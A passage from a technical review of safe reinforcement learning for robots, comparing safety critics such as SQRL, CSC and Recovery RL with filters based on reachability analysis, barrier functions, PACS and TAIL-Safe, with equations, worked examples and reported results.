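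PID control had more violations of the cost limit than PPO-Lagrangian on seven of the nine tasks, and CSPO still had 123 on Ant. This is expected of a method that tracks its limit closely. The highest reward usually lies at the limit, so a well-tuned method holds the cost there, and ordinary variation between rounds repeatedly pushes it over. Better damping makes these violations shorter and smaller, but it does not make them rare.

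Some of this variation remains in the final policy. Spoor and colleagues found large differences between runs with identical settings. On HalfCheetah with a limit of 25, the plain update had an average cost of 22.3 with a standard deviation of 15.1, so some runs must have ended well over the limit although the average was under it. A designer can test each finished policy and discard those that fail, or train with a stricter limit than the one that applies, an option that Spoor and colleagues raise. A stricter limit reduces the return more on some tasks than on others. Lowering it from 25 to 10 left the plain update's return almost unchanged on PointCircle, at about 42, but cut it from 22.8 to 6.6 on PointGoal.

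## Learning to predict failure during pretraining

Lagrangian methods and CPO learn which actions are dangerous by failing on the task itself. Srinivasan and colleagues try to move those failures into an earlier RL pretraining phase, where they do little harm. Their method, SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning), first trains a policy together with a safety critic, a network that estimates how likely an action is to lead to failure later. SQRL then trains the policy on a new task and uses the critic to limit which actions the policy can take.

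SQRL is a form of joint optimisation because one policy learns from both reward and estimated risk. Unlike PPO-Lagrangian, it relies on knowledge of danger carrying over from one task to another. For example, a robot arm that has learned in one task that glasses tip over should not need to break many more while learning the next task.

### The critic's equation

The designer supplies a failure label $I(s)$, which is 1 if a failure has happened in state $s$ and 0 otherwise. An episode ends at the first failure. The safety critic $Q_{\text{safe}}$ should then satisfy a Bellman equation, which defines the value of an action through the value of the next one:

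$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = I(s) + (1 - I(s))\,\gamma_{\text{safe}}\;\mathbb{E}_{s',a'}\big[Q_{\text{safe}}(s',a')\big]$$

If the glass is already broken in $s$, the first term is 1 and the factor $1 - I(s)$ removes the rest. If it is not, only the second term counts. This term averages the critic's value over the possible next states $s'$ and the actions $a'$ that the policy might take there, and multiplies the result by a safety discount $\gamma_{\text{safe}}$ between 0 and 1. Applying the equation over and over gives

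$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = \sum_{k \ge 1} \gamma_{\text{safe}}^{\,k}\; P(\text{first failure after } k \text{ steps})$$

for any state in which nothing has failed yet. Without the discount this would be the probability of ever failing. Training reduces the squared difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation on recorded steps.

Labelling only requires recognising a failure after it has happened, which is usually easy. Training then passes the value of 1 backwards from the broken glass to the push that broke it, and then to the approach that led to the push. This identifies the arm positions from which a glass can no longer be saved, so nobody has to list them.

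### How far ahead the critic looks

The discount gives an action a lower score when the failure it leads to is further away. With $\gamma_{\text{safe}} = 0.9$, an action that leads to certain failure three steps later scores $0.9^3 = 0.729$, and one that leads to certain failure twenty steps later scores $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$. If the designer blocks every action that scores above 0.15, the second action is allowed even though failure is just as certain. Blocking starts about eighteen steps before the failure. A slow arm can usually still avoid the failure at that point, but a running robot may already have lost its balance.

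Srinivasan and colleagues looked less far ahead. With their default discount of 0.7 and threshold of 0.1, an action certain to lead to failure six steps later scores 0.118 and is ruled out, while one certain to lead to failure seven steps later scores 0.082 and is allowed.

Small risks that recur also slip through. Suppose a walking robot has a 4% chance of falling at every step. With a discount of 0.7 its score is

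$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.04}{1 - 0.7 \times 0.96} \approx 0.085$$

which is below the threshold, yet the robot has a 98% chance of falling within 100 steps. A threshold of 0.1 therefore does not mean that one episode in ten may fail.

A longer horizon also has drawbacks. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) trained a critic to predict whether a simulated four-legged robot would stay up for the next $H$ steps. They trained on flat ground, then tested with stronger pushes on flat and uneven ground. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, gave the best compromise. At 50 steps, the critic tended to be too cautious under the changed conditions, which reduced the reward and sometimes the success rate. They attribute this to noisier training signals and overfitting to the training conditions. This evidence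 comes from one simulated robot, but it suggests that raising the discount towards 1 would not simply make SQRL safer.

### Pretraining with risky actions masked out

During pretraining, the policy learns an easier version of the task with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that rewards the policy for acting randomly as well as for doing the task. The randomness matters because the critic must be trained on many kinds of failure before it can predict them.

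Each round has two parts. First the policy acts freely for a number of steps, and SAC improves it from all the experience stored so far. Then the policy runs a few complete episodes with risky actions masked out, and the critic learns from those episodes. Masking sets the probability of every action above the threshold $\epsilon$ to zero and rescales the others:

$$\bar\pi(a \mid s) \propto \begin{cases} \pi(a \mid s) & \text{if } Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) \le \epsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

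Suppose the arm would push straight ahead with probability 0.5, go left with probability 0.3 and back off with probability 0.2, and the critic scores these actions 0.40, 0.08 and 0.01. With a threshold of 0.1, the masked policy never pushes straight ahead, and instead goes left 60% of the time and backs off 40%. During pretraining, Srinivasan and colleagues also favour actions that score just under the threshold, since those reveal most about where the critic's boundary between safe and unsafe actions is wrong.

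Training the critic on everything the robot has ever done would make it too pessimistic, although it would take fewer resources. The risk of an action depends on what the robot does next. Early in training, the arm moves at random, so moving the gripper to within five centimetres of a glass might end in breakage half the time. With a trained arm, the same movement might end in breakage one time in fifty. A critic that learns equally from both will estimate the risk at about 26%, and the mask will then forbid a movement that now rarely breaks the glass. Training on recent masked episodes avoids this, because in those episodes the robot behaves carefully after each recorded action. In an ablation on the quadruped, training the critic this way made falls rarer during pretraining and raised the reward during fine-tuning.

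Unlike the theory, the implementation draws the next action $a'$ from the policy without the mask when it computes the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. The stated reason is that an untrained critic predicts that nearly every action will fail and would reject most of the safe ones. The critic therefore estimates the risk of a policy somewhat less safe than the one that runs, which brings back part of the pessimism.

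### Fine-tuning on the target task

In the second phase, the policy starts from its pretrained parameters and learns the target task. At every step, the algorithm samples several actions, discards those whose estimated risk is above the threshold, and chooses among the rest according to their probability under the policy. If none passes, it takes the action with the lowest estimated risk. In practice, this is often a movement that steadies the robot and earns little reward for the rest of the episode.

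A mask alone would leave the policy proposing forbidden actions forever. SQRL therefore adds a constraint to the training objective. Apart from SAC's bonus for randomness, the policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,r(s,a) + \nu\,(\epsilon - Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a))\,\big]$$

where $\nu$ is a Lagrange multiplier, which here puts a price on predicted risk rather than on a count of past costs. The policy can learn to avoid an action in the target task before that action has caused a single failure there.

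Srinivasan and colleagues prove, under four assumptions, that every policy during fine-tuning keeps its discounted failure probability below $\epsilon$. The critic must be exact for everything the robot has experienced. The pretraining data must cover every state and action that comes up later. Every safe state must offer some action that can lead to another safe state. Finally, any action that can cause failure at the next step must do so with a probability greater than $\epsilon$. This last condition excludes the robot with a 4% chance of falling at each step, and most of the ways real robots fall. They say that they made the assumptions for the proof and that these do not hold in their experiments, so the support for SQRL comes from the experimental results.

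### Falls, drops and learning speed

The tests used three simulated domains, each with a pretraining task and a different target task.

| Domain | What changed after pretraining | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | An agent with noisy movements has to reach a goal, either over a narrow bridge or by a long detour | Falling into one of two lava pits |
| Quadruped locomotion | Target speed rose from 0.3 to 0.4 m/s; in a variant, foot friction rose by 25% | Falling over |
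| In-hand manipulation | A five-fingered hand had to turn a cube by one and a half quarter turns instead of one | Dropping the cube |

Two of the five baselines were CPO and plain SAC without a safety critic. A third adds estimated risk to the reward. The other two guard against bad outcomes, one by learning a distribution over returns and the other by taking a cautious estimate from an ensemble of networks. All five went through the same pretraining and fine-tuning as SQRL, so extra training does not explain SQRL's advantage.

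In the navigation task, the SQRL agent fell into the lava in 1% of attempts during fine-tuning. With SQRL, the quadruped fell about 5% of the time while it learned to walk faster, and with plain SAC it fell about three times as often. On the cube task, SQRL dropped the cube less often than any other method, but plain SAC learned to turn it better. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute this to SQRL's policy being too cautious.

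The paper shows learning speed as curves rather than a single number. SQRL learned the quadruped task faster and more steadily, while SAC's performance repeatedly collapsed. According to the paper, SAC kept trying new behaviours that ended episodes early, which left it little reward and little to learn from. So where failure ends the episode, caution can speed up learning. The cube task, the hardest of the three, is a counterexample.

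In the navigation task, raising the threshold made the agent take more risk. At 0.05 it took the long way around the lava pits, and at 0.2 it went straight between them. The designer has to set the threshold and the discount factor during pretraining, because trying out values on the target task would cause the failures the method is meant to prevent.

Thananjeyan and colleagues later retested SQRL with a shared pretrained critic and report that their own method did better. Their method uses the same critic equation to decide when a separate recovery policy takes over.

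### Overestimating risk on purpose

SQRL's designers worked to make their critic less pessimistic. At about the same time, *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) made the critic more pessimistic. Its method, CSC, generally has no separate pretraining phase, so the critic has to guide the policy before it has trained on much data. At that stage, overestimating danger is less harmful than underestimating it.

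CSC trains its critic to minimise

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[Q(s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\big(Q(s,a) - y\big)^2\Big]$$

where $D$ is the recorded experience and $y$ is the right-hand side of a Bellman equation like the one above. The last term is the ordinary training loss. The bracket after $\alpha$ lowers the estimated risk of actions on record and raises that of actions the present policy would choose. The two effects roughly cancel for an action that the robot has tried often. An action that the policy favours but has hardly tried ends up with an inflated risk.

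The algorithm samples actions from the policy until it finds one whose predicted risk is below a threshold. If none passes in 100 tries, it takes the least risky one. The threshold is $(1-\gamma)$ times the difference between the permitted failure probability $\chi$ and the failure rate in the previous round, or $(1-\gamma)(\chi - \text{failure rate})$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\chi = 0.03$ and a recent failure rate of 0.01, the threshold is 0.0002. If the recent rate was above $\chi$, the threshold is negative and the robot always takes the least risky action in its sample. The policy update uses a Lagrange multiplier and a trust region like CPO's.

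Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, each new policy fails with a probability of at most

$$\chi + B + \zeta - \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $B$ is the excess over the budget that CPO's bound permits, and the last two terms are new. The term $\zeta$ allows for error in measuring the failure rate from a limited number of episodes, and $\Delta$ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates the risk. If $\Delta$ is large enough, it cancels $B$ and the failure probability stays below $\chi$.

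With the settings used in the experiments, the overestimate $\Delta$ cannot be large enough to guarantee this. In the worst case, $\epsilon_C$, the largest change in risk that enters $B$, is 2. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, $\Delta$ would then have to exceed 28, but the algorithm caps the critic's output at 1. An overestimate of 0.5 would suffice only if no update changed the risk in any state by more than about 0.036. The bound explains why overestimation should help, but it does not certify the policies that the experiments produced. Values of $\alpha$ from 0.05 to 5 gave nearly the same performance, so the strength of the overestimation mattered less than the theory suggests.

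The experiments covered five simulated tasks: a point agent and a car that had to avoid traps, a robot arm that pushed an upright block without toppling it, the same arm pushing a block without leaving a marked area, and a walking quadruped. CSC cut the rate of failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, with similar or better rewards. CPO also eventually came close to zero failures, but CSC got there much sooner. Even with $\chi$ set to zero, CSC had quite a few failures at the start because the critic was still inaccurate, and the failure rate took about 500 episodes to drop below the chosen thresholds.

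Adding 1,000 recorded steps from the car task, labelled by hand as safe or unsafe, significantly reduced these early failures. For the quadruped, every method began with a controller that could already stand. Both uses of prior knowledge support SQRL's basic idea of learning about danger beforehand.

### If failure is expensive from the start

SQRL needs an environment where the robot's failures do little harm. *MESA* (Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) describes the difficulty of learning without such an environment. An agent must see enough unsafe behaviour to learn what to avoid, but producing more of that behaviour makes its training less safe. Records of past accidents, where they exist, can replace new failures, as Srinivasan and colleagues suggest for cars.

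Failures are usually collected in a simulator, but they can become scarce there too. As the policy improves, recent episodes contain fewer falls, and the critic may lose its ability to recognize them. Ju and colleagues therefore store unsafe experience separately and draw a fixed share of every training batch from it. This conflicts with SQRL's emphasis on recent data. Old failures help the critic keep recognizing falls, but many come from clumsier policies and could make it overestimate risk again. A designer has to choose between the two errors, and the published experiments do not establish how.

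Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026) drop the safety critic for this reason in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*. Their agent learns from a behaviour policy that stays within a set of safe states, and a penalty keeps the new policy close to it. The method requires a trusted controller or data without failures to supply the behaviour policy, and the agent cannot discover a better route that leaves familiar states. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that a policy fitted to safe data can still stray from it.

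### If the failure label is unreliable

A simulator can label failures exactly, but a real robot needs a sensor or a person to notice the broken glass, and either can miss it. With the earlier discount of 0.9 and threshold of 0.15, a push that has a 0.18 probability of breaking a glass at the next step scores 0.162, so the mask blocks it. If the camera misses one breakage in five and nothing later reveals it, the learned score drops to about 0.13 and the mask allows the push. The critic still looks well calibrated on its own data, because that data contains the same labeling errors. False alarms raise the score and make the mask block useful movements.

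Time limits cause a subtler error, because if an episode stops at step 500 while the robot is tipping over, the record shows no fall. *Arrive and Survive* (2026), which trains robots to reach goals using only a one-bit failure signal, counts such stretches as survived and lists this among its limitations. Ending episodes at varied points, or discarding the last few steps before a time limit, would reduce the error.

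### If the target task has different dangers

The critic's equation does not include the reward, so the critic may work for a new task. But the equation includes the next state and the policy's next action, so the estimates can become wrong if the robot's body, surroundings or policy changes. For example, a lean that was harmless at 0.3 m/s may lead to a fall at 0.4 m/s.

SQRL's target tasks differed only modestly from its pretraining tasks: a third more speed, a quarter more friction, an extra eighth of a turn. These results are little evidence of how SQRL would handle a hazard that was absent from pretraining. A robot arm that encountered only glasses in pretraining has no basis for scoring a movement towards somebody's hand, and its network may score that movement low as easily as high. Srinivasan and colleagues list such unfamiliar inputs as a topic for further work.

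Luo and colleagues tackle the case where the forbidden outcomes stay the same but the physics changes, for example because a motor has lost power. They train the critic so that it adapts quickly. With $L_i$ for the critic's loss in training environment $i$ and $\beta$ for a step size, they look for starting parameters $\psi$ that minimise

$$\sum_i L_i\big(\psi - \beta\,\nabla L_i(\psi)\big)$$

which is the loss after one step of adaptation rather than before it. The critic then adapts to the new environment on a dataset 10 to 100 times smaller than the original ones. In simulation this reduced violations in unseen environments by up to a factor of two. It still requires some data from the new environment, and a robot whose motor has just failed may not have any.

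Transferring whole policies has a mixed record. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, transfer helped in one of four environments, a walking task where training from scratch had produced needlessly cautious policies. In a reaching task, all methods but one exceeded the cost limit after transfer. *CRAX* suggests that policies trained without constraints are hard to make safe later, which would not apply to a policy that had a critic from the beginning. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026), on lane changing, warns that a mismatch between the old and new settings can make transfer harmful. It uses a teacher whose influence on the learner grows when safety costs are high and fades as the constraint is met.

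A pretrained critic can also end up performing worse than one trained from scratch. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) tested a critic that predicts task success instead of failure. After pretraining on 64 tasks, it gave a much higher success rate at first on unseen scenes and objects, but a critic trained from scratch caught up after one round of training and then overtook it. If safety critics behave the same way, pretraining may still be worthwhile, because an untrained critic allows most of its failures early on. The designer would then have to keep retraining the pretrained critic on the target task or replace it, and either would require new examples of failure from that task.

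## Keeping safety separate from the task

In SQRL, the safety critic is part of the task policy's training objective. Designers can instead train the task policy on reward alone and have a separate component handle failures.

Thananjeyan and colleagues argue that a single policy trained for both the task and safety tends to compromise on both. An agent must try unfamiliar actions to learn a task, but it must avoid many of those actions to stay safe. A task policy that trains on reward alone has a fixed objective, with no multiplier that changes during training.

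Learning the task and learning to keep it safe also require different data. Behaviour cloning on recordings of spilled drinks would produce a policy that spills drinks, but a component that predicts spills needs these recordings. People can stage the spills in advance, under supervision, so that the robot has fewer uncontrolled accidents while it learns the task. An engineer can then attach the trained component to a policy that somebody else trained, without retraining that policy.

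### Recovery RL

Recovery RL starts from recorded failures. For the navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues placed a simulated agent at random points and steered it into the nearest obstacle. For the task of pulling a red block from among others, they guided the gripper towards the block and added noise to its commands once it was close enough to knock something over. The recordings don't need to include any successes. In the block task they had 20,000 steps, of which only 363 showed a violation, and 1,000 steps were enough for good performance.

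A safety critic $Q_{\text{risk}}$ and a recovery policy both train on this data before the task begins. The critic uses the same equation as SQRL's. The recovery policy learns to choose actions with the lowest estimated risk. One version is a network that outputs such an action directly. The other simulates action sequences in a learned model of the robot's movements and picks the least risky one.

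The task policy then starts learning from reward alone. At each step it proposes an action $a_{\text{task}}$, and the robot executes

$$a = \begin{cases} a_{\text{task}} & \text{if } Q_{\text{risk}}(s, a_{\text{task}}) \le \epsilon \\ a_{\text{rec}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $a_{\text{rec}}$ comes from the recovery policy. The threshold $\epsilon$ lay between 0.05 and 0.35, depending on the task. The critic and the recovery policy go on learning from the new experience.

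How the robot records an action matters a great deal when the recovery policy has replaced it. Suppose the arm proposes to push straight ahead, the critic estimates the risk at 0.40, above the threshold of 0.25, and the recovery policy moves the gripper back by two centimetres. The task policy's data then records the proposed push, the gripper's new position two centimetres further back, and no reward. The data for the critic and the recovery policy records the movement the arm actually made.

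The task policy therefore learns that pushing ahead at that spot gets it nowhere, and it begins to propose something else. If its data contained the executed action, it would never see what follows from its own proposal and might keep repeating it. Without this relabelling, Recovery RL rarely completed the block task. In effect, the task policy trains in an altered world where every risky action has the consequences of the recovery action:

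$$P_\epsilon(s' \mid s,a) = \begin{cases} P(s' \mid s,a) & \text{if } Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) \le \epsilon \\ P(s' \mid s,a_{\text{rec}}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This partly answers the argument that only a joint policy can learn to approach the box from the other side. Each interruption delays the task policy and reduces its reward, so reinforcement learning can teach it a route without interruptions. But the task policy's reward doesn't include protecting the glasses, so the recovery policy has to stay attached after training. The altered world changes whenever the critic or the recovery policy does, so the usual theory of reinforcement learning applies to the task policy only if both stay fixed after pretraining.

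### Successes per violation

Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with five joint methods: a fixed penalty in the reward, a Lagrange multiplier on estimated risk, SQRL, a method whose penalty weight shrinks to zero on a schedule, and one that subtracts estimated risk from the reward. Every method learned the task with SAC, and all except the fixed penalty used the same pretrained critic, so the comparison is a fairly clean test of separating safety from the task. The six simulated domains were two open navigation tasks, a maze, a second maze that the agent saw only through camera images, the block task, and a version of the block task with a second arm that moves in and out of the way.

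The headline result is that Recovery RL trades off successes and violations 2 to 20 times more efficiently than the next best method. The measure behind it is

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{successes so far} + 1}{\text{violations so far} + 1}$$

where the added ones prevent division by zero. If two learners both succeed 399 times, one with 19 violations and the other with 99, their ratios are 20 and 4, a fivefold difference. With equal successes, a 20-fold advantage could mean 50 violations instead of 1,019, or 2 instead of 59. Single accidents matter a great deal at the low end, because a learner with 399 successes and no violations has a ratio of 400 and one violation halves it.

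The counts cover all of training, so the ratio measures safety during learning, not the safety of the finished policy. The ratio also doesn't account for how many failures the designer allows. A joint method that keeps its failure rate at a permitted 5% does what its designer asked, but scores far worse than a method that succeeds as often and fails 1% of the time.

Even so, the measure alone does not explain the result, because the joint methods often completed about as many tasks as Recovery RL but with many more violations. The exception was the block task with the moving arm, where Recovery RL completed fewer tasks than the best competing method.

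Some details of the set-up favoured Recovery RL. In the two block tasks, only the version that planned with a learned movement model clearly beat the joint methods, which had no such model. The version without the model did much worse, so planning may account for some of the advantage there. The critic's discount and threshold were tuned for Recovery RL and reused for the joint methods, although each joint method had its own penalty weight.

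The reward in the block task may also have made the conflict between the two aims larger than it needed to be. The arm receives −1 at every step until it lifts the block, and a violation ends the episode with no further reward or penalty. Ignoring discounting, an arm that topples the block after 5 steps scores about −5, which is higher than the −20 for lifting it after 20 steps. A joint method's penalty has to outweigh this incentive to fail early, whereas a recovery policy prevents the arm from ending the episode this way. The difference between the two approaches might have been smaller with a reward that did not favour early failure.

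The physical test used a da Vinci research robot, a surgical system with delicate, cable-driven arms. Using camera images, the robot had to bring the tip of its instrument within 2 mm of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles. Recovery RL's ratio was about three times the next best, but it was compared only with the Lagrange multiplier method and an agent without constraints, with three runs each. The result is encouraging for a real machine, though it is far too little evidence to rank separation against joint optimisation in general.

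### States from which failure is still avoidable

Recovery RL's critic estimates how likely the present combination of policies is to fail. Reachability analysis instead finds the states from which the robot could still avoid failure if it chose every later action as well as possible. It needs a safety margin $\ell(s)$, which is positive in acceptable states and negative in failures, such as the distance between the gripper and a glass. The value of a state is then

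$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\ell(s),\; \max_a V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\}$$

where $f(s,a)$ is the next state. $V(s)$ is the smallest margin that the robot will have from now on if it does its best. Where $V$ is negative, failure is certain even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

For example, suppose a gripper is moving towards a glass at 4 cm per step and can avoid it only by braking, which lowers its speed by 1 cm per step at each step. It will travel another $3 + 2 + 1 = 6$ cm before stopping. From a distance of 10 cm it stops 4 cm short, so $V = 4$. From 5 cm it hits the glass, so $V = -1$, although the current margin is still 5 cm. A filter therefore needs to check $V$, rather than only the distance, to start braking in time.

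$V$ does not depend on the task policy, because the formula uses the best action rather than the one a particular policy would choose. The same filter can therefore work with other task policies, unlike a critic such as SQRL's, which is specific to one policy.

Engineers can compute $V$ exactly for a system with a few state variables and known equations of motion, but nobody has such equations for an open bag of sweets. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) therefore runs the analysis inside a world model. Its latent safety filter uses the world model's compressed description of the camera images. A classifier trained on images that people labelled as safe or failed provides $\ell$. Reinforcement learning then approximates $V$ and a matching safety policy, using only futures predicted by the world model.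 At run time, the world model predicts the result of each proposed action. The robot takes that action if the predicted state's value is above a small threshold, and otherwise takes the safety policy's action.

In the hardware test, a robot arm had to lift an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The world model trained on 1,300 recordings: 1,000 of random movements, 150 of careful lifts and 150 of lifts that spilled. The filter was then applied to two diffusion policies, which learn by imitation and produce actions by gradually refining random noise. The weak policy learned from 100 demonstrations in which people lifted the bag by its closed end, with the opening secretly sealed. The strong policy learned from 100 careful lifts.

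| Policy | Runs with a spill, no filter | Runs with a spill, filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 11 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Strong | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

With the filter, the weak policy still spilled four times, but three of those spills lost a single Skittle, whereas it often lost about 85% of the bag without the filter. The strong policy still lifted the bag as before. The same filter also worked when a person steered the arm by hand, overriding a sharp upward pull but only slowing a sideways movement. This is good evidence that one safety component can serve several controllers. The test counted only runs in which the policy had grasped the bag, and for the weak policy it measured spills rather than completed lifts, so it doesn't show how much the filter hindered that policy.

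### Barrier functions and AEGIS

A control barrier function is another way to keep a robot out of failure. It is a function $h(x)$ that is positive in safe states and zero at their boundary. The filter picks the action closest to the policy's own choice that does not let $h$ fall too fast:

$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_u \lVert u - u_{\text{policy}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x) \ge -\alpha(h(x))$$

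With $\alpha(h) = 10h$ and $h$ the distance to a glass in metres, the gripper may approach at up to 1 m/s from 10 cm away and up to 10 cm/s from 1 cm away. Even if it always approaches at the highest permitted speed, the distance is $h(0)\,e^{-10t}$, which never reaches zero. If the policy commands 30 cm/s towards the glass and 20 cm/s sideways from 1 cm away, the filter cuts the approach speed to 10 cm/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged, so the gripper slides round the glass.

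Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, attached such a filter to a VLA model and named the result AEGIS. A vision-language model uses the instruction and the scene to identify the one object most likely to be in the way. A detector and depth cameras locate that object, and the software fits the smallest ellipsoid around it. A second ellipsoid encloses the gripper, and $h$ measures the distance between the two. Distance alone is a valid barrier here because the gripper in the robot model can change its velocity instantly. The braking gripper in the earlier example would need a function that also depends on its speed.

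Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper will not hit the obstacle if the system has picked the right object and the two ellipsoids fully enclose the gripper and the obstacle. The practical system can break the second condition because it discards the farthest 20% of the measured points as likely errors, which may cut off part of the obstacle. If there were two wine glasses on the table, AEGIS would protect only one from a collision.

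AEGIS was tested on SafeLIBERO, a benchmark of 1,600 simulated episodes with added obstacles. Using its full action space, the VLA model π0.5 avoided all collisions in 17% of episodes alone and 69% with AEGIS. Its success rate rose from 58% to 68% because it no longer knocked over objects that then blocked its way. These success rates include runs with collisions, so they do not measure how often the model completed the task safely. Results on another benchmark, SafeDojo, were less favourable.

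### Braking along the path

A filter can also keep the policy's path and change only the speed. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) call this path-consistent safety filtering, or PACS, in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*. Imitation-trained policies often output a short sequence of actions at once, and PACS turns each sequence into a smooth path. Before each small stretch of movement, it calculates where the robot would move while stopping after that stretch and everywhere a nearby person could be by then. If the two regions cannot touch, the robot moves on. Otherwise, it carries out the stop that passed the previous check, so a verified stop is always available.

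PACS needs measurements of where people and objects are, with known limits on the measurement error and on how fast those people and objects can move. With these, it guarantees that the robot touches nobody while moving. A second mode permits contact below an energy limit, for tasks such as taking a block from somebody's hand. The limit was 0.265 joules for an impact on a freely moving hand and 0.001 joules for a fork near the face.

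On a real arm, average success over four combinations of policy and task was 79% without PACS and 80% with it, so the braking had almost no effect on task completion. Without PACS, every run violated the safety rules, for 56% of the time on average. A violation means that the robot could not have ruled out a harmful contact at that moment, not that it hit anyone, so an unfiltered policy working beside a person was almost bound to fail this test. This makes the result on task completion the more useful finding.

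### Steering towards success

TAIL-Safe, which Ahmed and Begum (2026) present in *TAIL-Safe*, uses neither equations of motion nor a model of the obstacle. It relies on a digital twin, a realistic 3D copy of the scene that software builds from 100 photographs in about 20 minutes. The policy runs about 500 times in the twin with displaced objects and disturbed actions, and some 40% of these runs fail. From them the system learns a score $h(s,a)$ that combines whether the target object is in view, whether it looks familiar to the policy, and whether the gripper is well placed to grasp it. A second network looks ahead:

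$$Q(s,a) = \min\big(h(s,a),\; \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s'))\big)$$

This resembles the reachability formula, except that it uses the policy's own next action instead of the best one available. A negative $Q$ therefore means that this policy will probably fail from here, although another might succeed. When $Q$ is negative, TAIL-Safe adjusts the proposed action in up to ten small steps, each in the direction that raises $Q$ most, and stops once $Q$ is no longer negative.

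TAIL-Safe raised success from between 20% and 25% to 100% on two tasks, picking up a sweet and putting an object in a bowl, in 200 simulated and 50 real runs of each. Fifty successes in fifty runs are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 6%. The figures without TAIL-Safe are also inexact, because 25% of 50 runs is not a whole number. Ahmed and Begum claim only an empirical assurance, for objects displaced by at most 5 cm and rotated by at most 30°. They use "safety" to mean that the robot will complete the task as it learned it. None of the three components of the score measures whether the arm knocks over something else on the way, such as a wine glass.

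A related paper from the same laboratory, *To Do or Not to Do* (Ahmed, Akash and Begum, 2026), makes a stronger claim. It defines an "execution guarantee", under which a policy reaches its best attainable success rate as long as it stays within the set of states where the goal is visible and looks familiar. To keep the robot in this set, the paper uses Nagumo's 1942 condition that, at the edge of the set, the robot must always have a movement available that points inwards or along the edge. Formally, a robot that stays inside should always reach the goal. On the real robot, however, one policy succeeded in 85% to 87% of uncluttered runs with the recovery controller, compared with 55% to 62% without it. Either the robot sometimes left the set, or a clear and familiar view of the goal is not enough for success.

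| Method | What it requires | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Latent safety filter | Labelled images, including failures, and a world model that predicts them | Nothing formal |
| AEGIS | The identity, position and full shape of the obstacle | The gripper will not hit that obstacle |
| PACS | Positions of people and objects, with limits on their speed and on measurement error | No contact while moving, or none above an energy limit |
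| TAIL-Safe | A digital twin and about 500 simulated runs per task | Nothing formal |

The filters with safety proofs cover only collisions, because they need a geometric description of the danger. Nobody has written one for a spill, so for failures like this a designer has to settle for learned predictions.

### Stalled tasks

An overcautious filter can keep a robot from finishing its task. Nakamura and colleagues measured this in a simulation where an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. The task policy had already been trained with a penalty for toppling the red blocks. They compared their filter with one that used a critic trained like SQRL's, at two risk thresholds, over 50 runs each.

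| Filter | Safe success | Red block fell | Not finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL critic, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL critic, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

Halving the SQRL critic's threshold stopped most runs and prevented only a few more failures. Stalling is therefore a real but avoidable danger. The results provide little evidence about SQRL used as designed, because there the policy keeps learning under the critic's constraint and can find actions that pass. The best result came from a filter around a policy whose reward already included a penalty, which suggests that the two approaches can work together.

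Defenders of separation can also argue that a robot that stalls is often better than one that breaks a glass. Ahmed and colleagues argue that a robot in the field should often not start a task if nobody can assure its safety, and Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest calling a human supervisor when the recovery policy cannot handle the situation. This argument works for an arm over a table but not for a running robot, which falls if it just stops.

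### Unfamiliar states

A filter that deflects the arm can move it into positions absent from the demonstrations, where an imitation-trained policy may behave erratically. Römer and colleagues tested this with an arm that sorted blocks while a person reached into the same space. The policy succeeded in 43% of runs with a barrier-function filter and in 80% with PACS. The recorded paths show that the barrier function pushed the arm out of the region the demonstrations covered, and the arm often did not return. In three simulated tasks with a moving object, the average success rate was 4% with the barrier function and 69% with PACS in its stricter mode.

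PACS avoids the problem by slowing the robot without changing its path. The policy takes camera images and joint angles as input but not speeds, so its inputs still resemble its training data when the robot slows down. But braking helps only if the obstacle moves away. The arm would stop in front of a wine glass and stay there. Römer and colleagues leave obstacles that hardly move to future work.

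Something has to change the path for such obstacles, and the results for AEGIS show that this need not ruin the policy. Average success rose on SafeLIBERO, but it fell from 54% to 46% on the benchmark's long tasks, where the policy has more time to go off course after a detour. Hu and colleagues report that avoiding an obstacle sometimes lifts the arm to heights that are rare in the training data, and they recommend collecting more data there. That would probably help, but part of the filter's appeal is that it works with any policy without changing it. Detours are less of a problem for Recovery RL, because its task policy learns with the recovery policy already in place.

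### Errors about danger

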